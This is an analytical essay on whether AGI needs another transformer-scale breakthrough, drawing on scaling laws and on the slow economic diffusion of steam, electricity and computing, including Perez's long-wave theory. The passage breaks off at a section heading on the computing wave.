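# Long Technology Cycles and the Source of Future AI Progress: Another Transformer-Scale Breakthrough or Compounding on Existing Methods

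## The question and the terms it needs

Leaders of the largest AI companies disagree about whether current methods can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs". He counted the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, among earlier breakthroughs of that kind. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models of the current type are "going to go to AGI".

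Progress in AI can be compared with the histories of steam, electricity and computing. Each took decades to change the economy and improved through a few breakthroughs and many refinements. Applying those histories to AI requires some terms, most of them from machine learning.

### Networks, compute and scaling laws

In the 1970s AI researchers built a medical program by asking doctors how they spot bacterial infections and writing down hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out whatever the doctors could not put into words, as *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, on the news site Transformer, points out. A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of rules. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to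 the sum and passes the output on. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) treats deep learning as curve fitting, conceptually the same task as fitting a straight line or a cubic to points on a graph. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and telling dogs from cats means finding a function that turns those numbers into 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A researcher picks a general form for the function and leaves its parameters open. A second function, the loss, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss.

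A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they are connected. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The larger model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using an estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is nearly ten trillion operations per chip per second.

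A scaling law relates training compute to loss. The usual shape is a power law,

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. (Fuller versions add a floor that the loss never gets below.) On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which makes it tempting to extend. The exponent b is small. With b = 0.05, a value picked for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the next factor of ten takes another 11 percent off what remains.

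Scaling laws describe observed trends, which are not guaranteed to continue. They also predict loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and what a model can do at a given loss must be determined separately. There is less public evidence on scaling for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, the podcast host Patel told Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei answered that Anthropic sees the same scaling there as in training on text, across many kinds of task.

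### What the transformer changed

Before 2017, the leading networks for language were recurrent, and the most prominent was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and computes the state at position t from the word at t and the state at t − 1. The LSTM adds gates, learned functions that set how much of the old memory carries over at each step, so early information fades more slowly.

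This design has two drawbacks. Step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished, so a chip that can perform thousands of operations at once is idle for much of the training run. Information from the first word must also pass through 499 updates to reach the five-hundredth, and it may be lost in the process.

The transformer drops the recurrence and relies on an operation known as attention. For every position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at all positions, which yields a score for each pair, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

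Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

with the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key. (Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.) In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the position of "was" can draw on "dog" directly and give "cats" a small weight. Nothing has to travel through the words in between.

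All positions go through this calculation together as one big matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very well. The number of sequential steps therefore no longer grows with the length of the text. Any two words are also a single operation apart, however long the text is.

The drawback is that attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation in that part of the network. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that their layer needed less computation than a recurrent one only when the text had fewer positions than the network's internal lists had entries (512 in their base model), which was true of most sentences in translation work. The parallelism also helps mainly in training, when the whole text is already available. A transformer still generates text one token at a time. But the gain in training mattered most. The tutorial *Word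 Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the absence of recurrence let researchers train language models efficiently on huge amounts of data.

By 2017, researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for some time. The new step that year was removing the recurrent part.

### Breakthrough and compounding, defined

Scaling laws supply a unit for comparing methods. Suppose a new method reaches a loss 5 percent lower than the old one at the same compute. With b = 0.05, the old method would need about 2.8 times as much compute to catch up. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method follows a × C^(−b) and the new one a′ × C^(−b′), setting the two losses equal gives

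gain = (a / a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1).

When the exponents are the same, the second factor is 1 and the gain is the same for small and very large models. When the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. Even a small difference, such as an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.05, raises the gain by 26 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, or about fourfold over six such increases.

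A transformer-scale breakthrough is a single change of method whose gain over the best earlier method is comparable to the transformer's gain over the LSTM. The comparison is with the best earlier method because a weak baseline would exaggerate the gain. Several years of small improvements added together don't count as a single change, but one change can include several parts, as the transformer did when it combined them in one paper in service of one idea. "Comparable" can only be approximate because the transformer's own gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured.

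If the old method lacks an ability at any amount of compute, the gain from adding it has no finite value. A single change that supplied an important ability of this kind would surely count. Hassabis named continual learning (a model keeps changing as it gains experience, while today's models stay fixed after training), better memory, and long-term planning, and some of these could be such abilities. Part of the dispute is therefore whether present methods can't achieve them at all or would just need a lot of compute.

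Compounding on existing methods is progress by multiplying many smaller gains in compute, architecture details, data, training stages and tools, none as large as the gain from the transformer. Ten changes worth a factor of 1.5 each multiply to a factor of about 58, provided they don't overlap, for example by removing the same waste. A single breakthrough could also produce a 58-fold gain, so identifying which kind of progress occurred over some period requires knowing the sizes of the separate steps, not just the total.

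Compounding still involves new ideas. Hassabis, who leans towards thinking a breakthrough is needed, sees plenty of room left for "tweaking and innovating on top of" known techniques, and he thinks scaling up takes innovation too.

### Degrees of novelty

People use "new paradigm" for changes of very different depth. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI methods as a family tree, with the multi-layer network of 1967 as a distant ancestor, modern deep learning at 2010, the transformer at 2017, and chatbot training and step-by-step reasoning as recent branches. The useful question is then how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's models. Most proposals fall into four levels, from the shallowest change to the deepest.

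1. A component changed inside the transformer. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the network needs a signal for each word's position. Vaswani and colleagues built that signal from fixed sine waves, then tried letting the network learn it, and got nearly identical results.
2. A new training stage. The architecture stays and the training gains a step. Brockman described OpenAI's sequence to Kantrowitz: pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, reinforcement learning has the model apply that knowledge to problems, and further work settles its behaviour and usability.
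3. A new architecture. The move from the LSTM to the transformer is the obvious example. A current candidate is JEPA, the design that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours. As the news site Transformer describes it, JEPA compresses its input into an abstract summary and makes its predictions there, where a language model predicts the next word itself. (This alters what the network predicts as much as how its parts connect, so it straddles the second and third levels.)
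4. A learning method that is not deep learning. Evolutionary search is one: it makes random variations on a set of candidate programs, keeps those that score best and repeats, with no neural network required. Hybrids are more common in practice. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined deep networks with a tree search through possible moves, and its AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary search.

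These levels rank changes by how much of the existing method they discard, not by how much they improve results. A new training stage can be very useful and an entirely new learning method useless. Someone who says "we need no new architecture" and someone who says "we need another big breakthrough" could therefore both be right, if the breakthrough is a way of training transformers.

### Necessary, likely, valuable

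People arguing about the next breakthrough tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies another: that it is necessary for AGI, that it is likely to come within some period, and that it would be valuable.

Amodei considers an advance in continual learning likely and worth having, but perhaps unnecessary. He told Patel that training plus what a model can pick up from the text in front of it "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he was not certain. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and said Anthropic was working on it.

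Hassabis holds a different combination of views. In January 2026 he thought that more breakthroughs were probably necessary and that AGI was five to ten years off. By October he had shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The same article lists continual learning, memory and reasoning as problems he had called unsolved in April. Evidently a person can believe that something is missing and still expect AGI soon. Astral Codex Ten argues against inferring "AGI is far away" from "AGI needs a new paradigm".

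Whether a breakthrough is necessary also depends on the capability being sought. Hassabis's target is every cognitive ability that humans have, up to producing a theory like general relativity, plus physical skill. Amodei's "country of geniuses", in the description Patel quoted back to him, means intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners and the ability to use ordinary computer interfaces. Two people could agree completely about the technology and still disagree about whether a breakthrough is necessary because one has a harder target.

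The claims also need different evidence. How often large advances came in the past is evidence about how likely the next one is. Measurements of how much the transformer helped are evidence about how valuable such an advance can be, but they are easily misread as showing that the next stretch of progress requires another breakthrough.

### Improvement and diffusion

How fast AI systems improve is a separate question from how fast firms and households put them to use, which is called diffusion. Amodei describes two exponential curves, one for what models can do and a second, downstream of it, for their spread through the economy. His most extreme comparison is the polio vaccine, which has existed for more than half a century, yet health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote places. The remaining cases are not evidence that vaccine research has stalled, and a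 better vaccine next year would not be much of a guide to when the last villages will get one.

Similarly, when a company needs months to approve a coding tool because lawyers, security staff and several layers of management must agree to it, the delay comes from the company rather than the tool. Conversely, a record score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about next year's economic output.

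Patel thinks people rely too heavily on this distinction. He told Amodei that hiring is slow and risky, yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so software that could really do the work ought to spread more easily than new staff do. He himself still hires humans to pick the best clips from a transcript, because language models do a seven-out-of-ten job and he has no way to help them improve over time as an employee would. In a case like that, slow adoption is evidence about the state of the technology. If a firm holds back because the system makes mistakes, its reluctance is evidence about both questions, but if the system works and the firm's legal department is still reviewing the contract, the delay is evidence only about diffusion.

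## General-purpose technologies and why their effects took decades

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology to describe inventions such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the microchip. *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995) gives three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving for a long time, and advances in it make research more productive in the industries that use it ("innovational complementarities"). Electric motors, for example, lowered factories' energy bills and also let engineers design better factories.

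AI meets the criterion of continued improvement most easily. Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer mainly on translation in 2017, and within a decade models based on it were writing software and solving competition mathematics. The case for breadth is less complete. The same language model can draft a contract, fix a program and tutor a student, but only about a fifth of US firms used AI in 2026. AI also has complementarities with other fields, such as biology, where researchers now use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to plan experiments. Such examples don't measure how much AI raises the productivity of research as a whole.

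A strict reading of the criteria for a general-purpose technology would exclude steam. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, notes that steam power had almost no effect on British agriculture and most services, and that the engine hardly improved between 1800 and about 1840. A loose reading admits too many technologies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry about published lists that run from the waterwheel to lasers and flexible manufacturing, since history may be too short for so many revolutions. AI is probably a general-purpose technology, but we can't predict from that alone when its effects will arrive.

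### The lag in three cases

Crafts compared steam, electricity and computing by growth accounting. This method splits the growth of an economy's output into a part due to more labour, a part due to more capital, and a remainder called total factor productivity, or TFP. A new technology can contribute in three ways:

- through the new equipment itself (the growth of the stock of equipment, times the share of national income that it earns);
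- through rising productivity in the industry that makes the equipment, times that industry's share of output;
- through spillovers, which are gains to the users beyond what the equipment earns for its owners.

Much of the delay occurs because a new technology can grow quickly and still be too small a part of the economy to raise overall growth much. The capital stock of Britain's railways grew by 17.5 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, but railway capital earned only 0.9 percent of national income. Its contribution to growth was therefore 0.009 × 17.5, or about 0.16 percentage points a year.

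| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

James Watt invented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam made no appreciable difference to British growth until the railway age began in 1830, about 60 years later. Thomas Edison started selling electric power in 1882, and its large effect came after 1919, about 37 years later. Computing can reasonably be dated from the microprocessor of 1971, and its surge came in the late 1990s, about 25 years later.

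For years, computing seemed to have no effect on productivity. The economist Edward Denison estimated that US productivity growth fell from 1.66 percent a year before 1973 to 0.08 percent in 1973–82, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Crafts thinks Solow's puzzle came from unrealistic expectations. Even before 1990, computing was adding more to growth than steam had in any of the three periods, and about as much as electricity had over a comparable period. The comparison partly depends on better statistics, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for rising quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's contribution before 1995.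 Without it, computing would still have contributed far more than steam and about as much as electricity.

### Inside the electrified factory

In the best-known account of these delays, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. In 1899 electric light had reached 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. It took about two more decades for motors to supply half of that power.

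In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' reports to reconstruct how factories powered their machines. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a single breakdown could stop the factory.

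The first electrified factories kept all of this and replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners already had the shafts and knew their faults, so it was cheaper to replace only the engine.

In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each cluster of related machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. A department could switch off its motor when it had no work, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. Yet fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a 25 percent fuel saving, on its own, lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

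The third arrangement was unit drive, with a motor on every machine. The motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group, but without shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the building, and the building could be lighter because its roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, so they may describe the better cases. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

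According to Devine, most observers by 1904 expected nearly all large tools to end up with unit drive, but the productivity surge was still 15 years away. David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, and owners who combined old and new equipment in one factory often couldn't take full advantage of electricity. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17, once large central stations and longer transmission lines were in place. Firms then built many new factories in the 1920s and could design them for unit drive from the start. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

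Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found an acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions in a few industries. They also compared industries by how far each had adopted unit drive. An estimate that Crafts takes from this comparison attributes 2.4 percentage points of annual manufacturing productivity growth to unit drive, or about half of the acceleration.

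David and Wright attribute much of the large remainder to the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often, just as reliable staff began to matter more in the new plants.

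In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois argues that the gains of the 1920s were spread across sectors, and that America's tolerance for creative destruction explains them better than electricity or the car. Sector figures only partly support him. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by about 76 percent in manufacturing, 41 percent in mining and 14 percent in farming, so all three sectors gained, but manufacturing gained far more.

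### Why measured productivity can fall first

Redesigning a factory costs money before it earns any. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson based a theory of measured productivity on this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also invest in new procedures, training and software. Statisticians miss much of this investment because the firm produces it for its own use instead of selling it.

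A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign production for two years. When they return, the new process raises everyone's output by 20 percent.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Units made | Units per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 |

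Measured productivity drops by 10 percent and then jumps by a third, roughly forming a J on a graph. Both movements are at least partly measurement errors. In years 1 and 2 the ten redesigners were producing a better process, and if statisticians had counted it at cost, output would have stayed at 100. In year 3 the statistics overstate the productivity gain. Part of the extra output is the return on 20 worker-years of earlier investment, but because nobody recorded that investment, all of it looks like a spontaneous gain in productivity.

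The effect on a whole economy depends on how many firms are at each stage. If two firms are each losing 10 percent during redesign for every one that has finished and gained 20 percent, the losses cancel the gain and national productivity is flat. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a follow-up to David's work on the dynamo, likewise includes spending on learning among the reasons digital technology took so long to show up in measured productivity.

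The J-curve theory is easy to misuse because it predicts flat productivity early on, which is also what we would see if the technology were useless and never raised productivity. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that firms are redesigning their work and that those that have finished are doing better.

### The case for a slow course, and the replies

The economists Robin Hanson and J. Bradford DeLong have doubted that today's AI will break with the historical pattern. The argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and such technologies pay off only after firms change their equipment, skills and organisation. Those changes take decades because firms replace equipment when it wears out and people learn slowly. If so, AI's large economic effects are decades away, however good the systems are.

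Hanson tested part of this with Keller Scholl in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), which used expert ratings of how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The same job features predicted automation throughout the period, and increases in automation predicted neither changes in pay nor changes in employment. Scholl and Hanson saw no sign of a revolution, but their data end before the current language models, so the study shows how gradual automation was under older software. DeLong's reasons come from a longer history. In *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), he describes an economy that technology has remade about once a generation since 1870, with institutions struggling to catch up each time. On that view, AI would be the next technology to do this.

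One reply is that AI's users don't need new infrastructure. Electricity required power stations, transmission lines and wiring in every building, whereas people can use a language model over the internet on computers and phones they already own. This removes one of the causes that David and Wright identified, the late arrival of cheap power, but not another, that scrapping a working factory was unprofitable. An office that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is like the Taftville mill, which added a motor without reorganizing its work.

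Another reply is that the lags have been shrinking, from 60 years to 37 to 25, but this trend is weak evidence because it rests on three cases and depends on the choice of starting dates. If the next lag were two-thirds as long as computing's, it would last about 17 years, or until about 2039 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, and counting from then would make the first lag nearly 120 years. Counting from 1946, when engineers unveiled ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, would make computing's lag 50 years, which is longer than electricity's. David himself cautioned in *The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror* (1989), an earlier version of his study, that the analogy between computer and dynamo has many limits if taken literally.

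The reply with the largest consequences is that AI may be a new method of invention, as Crafts suggested in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021). A steam engine couldn't help design the next engine, but AI can contribute to research, including research on how to use AI. In the toy firm, AI would do some of the work of the ten redesigners. If it did half, the firm would give up 5 units a year instead of 10, or finish the redesign in one year instead of two.

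How well this reply holds depends on what causes the delay. AI may write the new software in an afternoon, but a factory lease still runs for its term, a drug still has to go through trials, and a manager who distrusts the system still has to see it work for a while. The reply is strongest for software firms, where nearly all of the redesign is software, and much weaker for hospitals and construction.

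### Adoption so far

Consumers adopted AI faster than they adopted electricity. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. Electric light had reached 3 percent of American homes 17 years after Edison began selling power. Opening a free account is a much smaller commitment than wiring a house, so the comparison is weak evidence of how deeply people use AI, but it supports the claim that existing networks shorten the first stage.

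Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses that say they use it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, or about 6 points a year, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). At that rate, it would pass 50 percent around early 2031. The share of factory machine power that came from electric motors rose from under 5 percent in 1899 to 25 percent in 1909, or about 2 points a year. AI appears to be spreading about three times as fast, but the comparison favors AI because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with it, while the electricity figures measure the share of all machine power.

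The evidence on results favours the slow view. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings was flat at 37 percent. This resembles the early part of a J-curve, when investment rises before results do. The same pattern would also appear if many companies were deploying agents that don't work well enough.

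A survey of this kind can't distinguish between those explanations. Companies report whether they see an effect, not how large it is, so the gains at the 37 percent could have doubled without changing that number. Even so, nothing in these figures resembles the 1920s. So far, the evidence supports the fast view on access but gives it little support on earnings.

### Where slow diffusion also slows improvement

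The historical lags are mainly evidence about diffusion. Electricity shows this best, because a good design existed long before it took full effect. Manufacturers were reporting gains of 20 to 30 percent from unit drive (a separate motor for each machine) in 1901, yet some factories still used a motor to turn shafts in the 1960s. A better motor would have done little for those owners. Similarly, AI could take 20 years to transform hospitals even if AI systems improved rapidly throughout.

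Steam is a partial exception, because part of its delay came from the engine itself. For decades, water power was cheaper for most users, and the price of steam power did not halve until the mid-1850s, as engines moved to higher pressures. The slow spread of steam as of 1820 was therefore largely not the fault of conservative mill owners. A lag reflects slow diffusion only if the technology was already good enough, and whether AI is good enough is disputed for many of its present uses.

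Slow diffusion can also limit funding for improvement, because AI companies pay for larger training runs with revenue and with investment based on expected revenue. If customers take ten years to reorganise, some of that revenue arrives late, and investors may not wait for it. Physical supply is another constraint, because power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. American factories similarly had to wait until the First World War for central power stations. In AI, these delays affect development as well as use, because training models requires the same chips and electricity as running them.

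If, as an assumed example, training compute grows fourfold each year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and takes about 2.8 years to increase a thousandfold. If shortages of capital, power or chips cut the growth of compute to twofold a year, the same increase takes about 3.9 years. If compute stops growing, it takes about 6.3 years with methods improving at the same rate, and probably longer, since researchers need compute to find and test better methods.

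## Long waves of technology and where AI would stand in one

Some economists see the slow spread of steam, electricity and computing as part of a repeating pattern of long waves, which are supposed cycles of about 40 to 60 years in technology and economic growth. If these cycles are real, it might be possible to work out how far AI is through one and when its largest economic effects will arrive.

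### From Kondratiev to Perez

The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev made the first systematic case for long waves in 1925. *Technological innovation and long waves* (Rosenberg, 1994) lists the data Kondratiev used: prices, interest rates, wages, foreign trade, industrial production and consumption in France, Britain and, to a lesser extent, the United States. He concluded that the cycles averaged 50 years. *The Theory of Long Waves* (Day) gives Kondratiev's dates: capitalism expanded from 1789 to 1809, stagnated until 1849, expanded again until 1873 and then declined. Kondratiev therefore had only two cycles to work with, and the first lasted 60 years.

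Joseph Schumpeter attributed the waves to technology in *Business Cycles* (1939). In his account, major innovations come in clusters. Early profits attract imitators, whose investment lifts the whole economy until the opportunities run out. According to Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, most economists ignored this theory during the steady growth after the Second World War. Christopher Freeman, Carlota Perez and others revived it in the 1980s.

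Kondratiev and Schumpeter tried to explain upswings and downswings in economic growth. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, instead explains how a group of related technologies spreads and changes the rest of the economy, a process she calls a "great surge of development". Each surge begins with a breakthrough that opens up many profitable uses and has a key input that is cheap and getting cheaper: water power in the first, then coal, steel, oil and microchips.

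*Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) divides a surge into three parts. Financiers lead the installation period, which lasts two or three decades. They back new companies and pay for new infrastructure, and their enthusiasm eventually becomes a bubble. Meanwhile, established firms resist methods that make their skills obsolete, and income concentrates at the top.

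The turning point is the crash and the recession after it. Investors' losses weaken the influence of finance, and public anger pushes governments to regulate it and build new institutions. How long this takes depends on politics. Britain's railway panic came in 1848 and the Victorian boom began two years later, but after 1929 the United States needed the New Deal and a world war before its own boom began.

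The deployment period also lasts two or three decades. Producers take over from speculators and use the infrastructure left over from the bubble, and the new methods spread to older industries. Public institutions typically copy those methods 20 to 30 years after firms do. When the technology's possibilities run out, investors look for something new and the next installation period begins.

### Four intervals

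Perez's surges have the following dates.

| Start | Opening event | Object of the mania | Recession at the turning point | Years to next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens in Cromford, England | Canals | 1793–97 | 58 |
| 1829 | Trial of the Rocket locomotive for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Railways | 1848–50 | 46 |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Infrastructure abroad, funded from London | 1890–95 | 33 |
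| 1908 | Ford's first Model T | Cars, housing, radio, aviation, electricity | 1929–43 (US) | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor | Internet companies, emerging markets | 2007–? | |

The mean interval is (58 + 46 + 33 + 63) / 4 = 50 years, which, counted from 1971, would put the next start in 2021, close to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But the shortest interval would put it in 2004 and the longest in 2034, so almost any date proposed for AI would fit.

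Even that 30-year window is too narrow. If the intervals are independent draws from the same distribution, the fifth has a one-in-five chance of being the shortest and a one-in-five chance of being the longest, which leaves a 60 percent chance that the next surge starts between 2004 and 2034. If the intervals also follow a bell curve, a window with a 95 percent chance of containing the next start runs from about 1973 to 2069.

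The 50-year average is also less informative than it looks. The four intervals span the 200 years from 1771 to 1971, so their mean is 50 years regardless of the three dates in between. It would still be 50 if Perez had dated the second, third and fourth surges to 1780, 1790 and 1800. A historian who merged two of the surges would get a mean of 67 years, and one who found an extra surge would get 40.

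### Objections to the waves

In *Technological Innovation and Long Waves*, the economic historians Rosenberg and Frischtak (1984) argued that an innovation theory of long waves has to explain how new technologies cause the whole economy to rise and then fall, and why the next group of technologies arrives about half a century later. Rosenberg accepts that growth varies a lot over long periods, but he asks whether the variation is more than a sum of random events and whether it recurs regularly enough to be called waves.

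Freeman and his colleagues proposed possible mechanisms, such as links between industries and the extra demand created by investment. Nuvolari complains that they never measured these systematically.

*Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), a survey otherwise sympathetic to Schumpeter, explains that the statistical evidence for a fixed period is weak. Output grows over the centuries, so researchers have to subtract a trend before looking for cycles in what remains. If the trend is a flexible enough curve, the remainder can show a long cycle of almost any length. Researchers have also used spectral analysis, which splits a series into oscillations of different lengths and measures the strength of each. A real 50-year cycle would appear as a peak at 50 years, but in most economic series the variation gets steadily stronger at longer periods, with no clear peak. The data are also short for this purpose,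 since detecting a 50-year cycle takes at least 100 to 200 years of annual figures.

Innovations cluster, but apparently at random. Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested lists of major innovations against the assumption that innovations arrive independently at a slowly rising rate. The yearly counts varied more than that assumption allows, so some clustering was real, but tests found no regular spacing between the clusters.

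Historians can also choose the opening events in hindsight. Perez usually dates mass production from the Model T in 1908, but in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) she dates it from Ford's assembly line in 1913. Using 1913 changes the last two intervals from 33 and 63 years to 38 and 58, and moves the window for the next surge to 2009–2029. A table in the Encyclopedia.com entry *Long Waves*, adapted from a 2005 publication, divides the same history at 1800, 1856, 1916, 1970 and 2025. Those periods are much more regular than Perez's, at 54 to 60 years, but the last date was still 20 years away when the table's source was published.

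Another problem is that technologies remain in use after the next wave begins. Nuvolari estimates that steam engines made up 7.2 percent of the capital stock in British mining and manufacturing in 1830, 9.8 percent in 1870 and 12.3 percent in 1907. Steam's share was still rising a generation after the surge of steel and electricity supposedly began. He prefers the traditional scheme of three industrial revolutions, in which groups of technologies can last more than a century and are less closely tied to economic growth.

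### What defenders reply

Defenders of long waves answer that critics demand too much regularity. Schumpeter wrote that his model did not imply a constant period, and that it was unjustified to deny a phenomenon for failing to meet "arbitrary standards of regularity". *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* similarly argues that a rough rhythm of 40 to 60 years is not mystical, because a radical technology has little effect at first, then its effect grows and later fades.

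Perez (2021) says in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* that a new technological revolution comes together only when the previous one is exhausted. While a technology still offers good returns, engineers, managers and banks have reasons to stay with it. Their training and equipment fit it, and inventions that don't fit struggle to get funding. Once returns fall, those reasons weaken, and technologies that had been developing separately can combine.

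The weaker claim has some support. In a model Silverberg built with Doris Lehnert, innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, and firms gradually invest in the more profitable ones. The simulated economy has strong swings lasting 40 to 60 years, although nothing in it repeats on a fixed schedule. Transport and energy systems have also replaced one another at surprisingly regular intervals of around 50 years, though Silverberg calls the reason "still a mystery".

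These replies make long waves more plausible, but they also mean the waves can't be used to predict dates. If a surge lasts until its possibilities run out and its turning point lasts until governments act, when the next surge comes depends on how much is left to invent and on politics. Silverberg also worries that Schumpeter didn't make clear what evidence would count against his theory.

The computing surge shows how serious that worry is. In 2012, after the crashes of 2001 and 2007–08, Perez wrote that the pendulum was "ready to swing back" towards deployment, but apparently it didn't. Whenever the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger asked her when deployment would begin, she answered that the necessary changes in finance had not happened. In 2017, he reports, she explained that people live longer, so the older generation had been slow to hand over power to people who grew up with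 computers. The analyst Ben Thompson, who admires her scheme, disagrees with her about the move to deployment (Wladawsky-Berger, 2022). An installation period that should have taken 20 or 30 years had lasted 54 by 2025, if it was still going on. Her explanations may be right, but she gave them after the delay, and a scheme that allows for a delay this long is hard to prove wrong.

### Late in the computing wave, or early in a sixth

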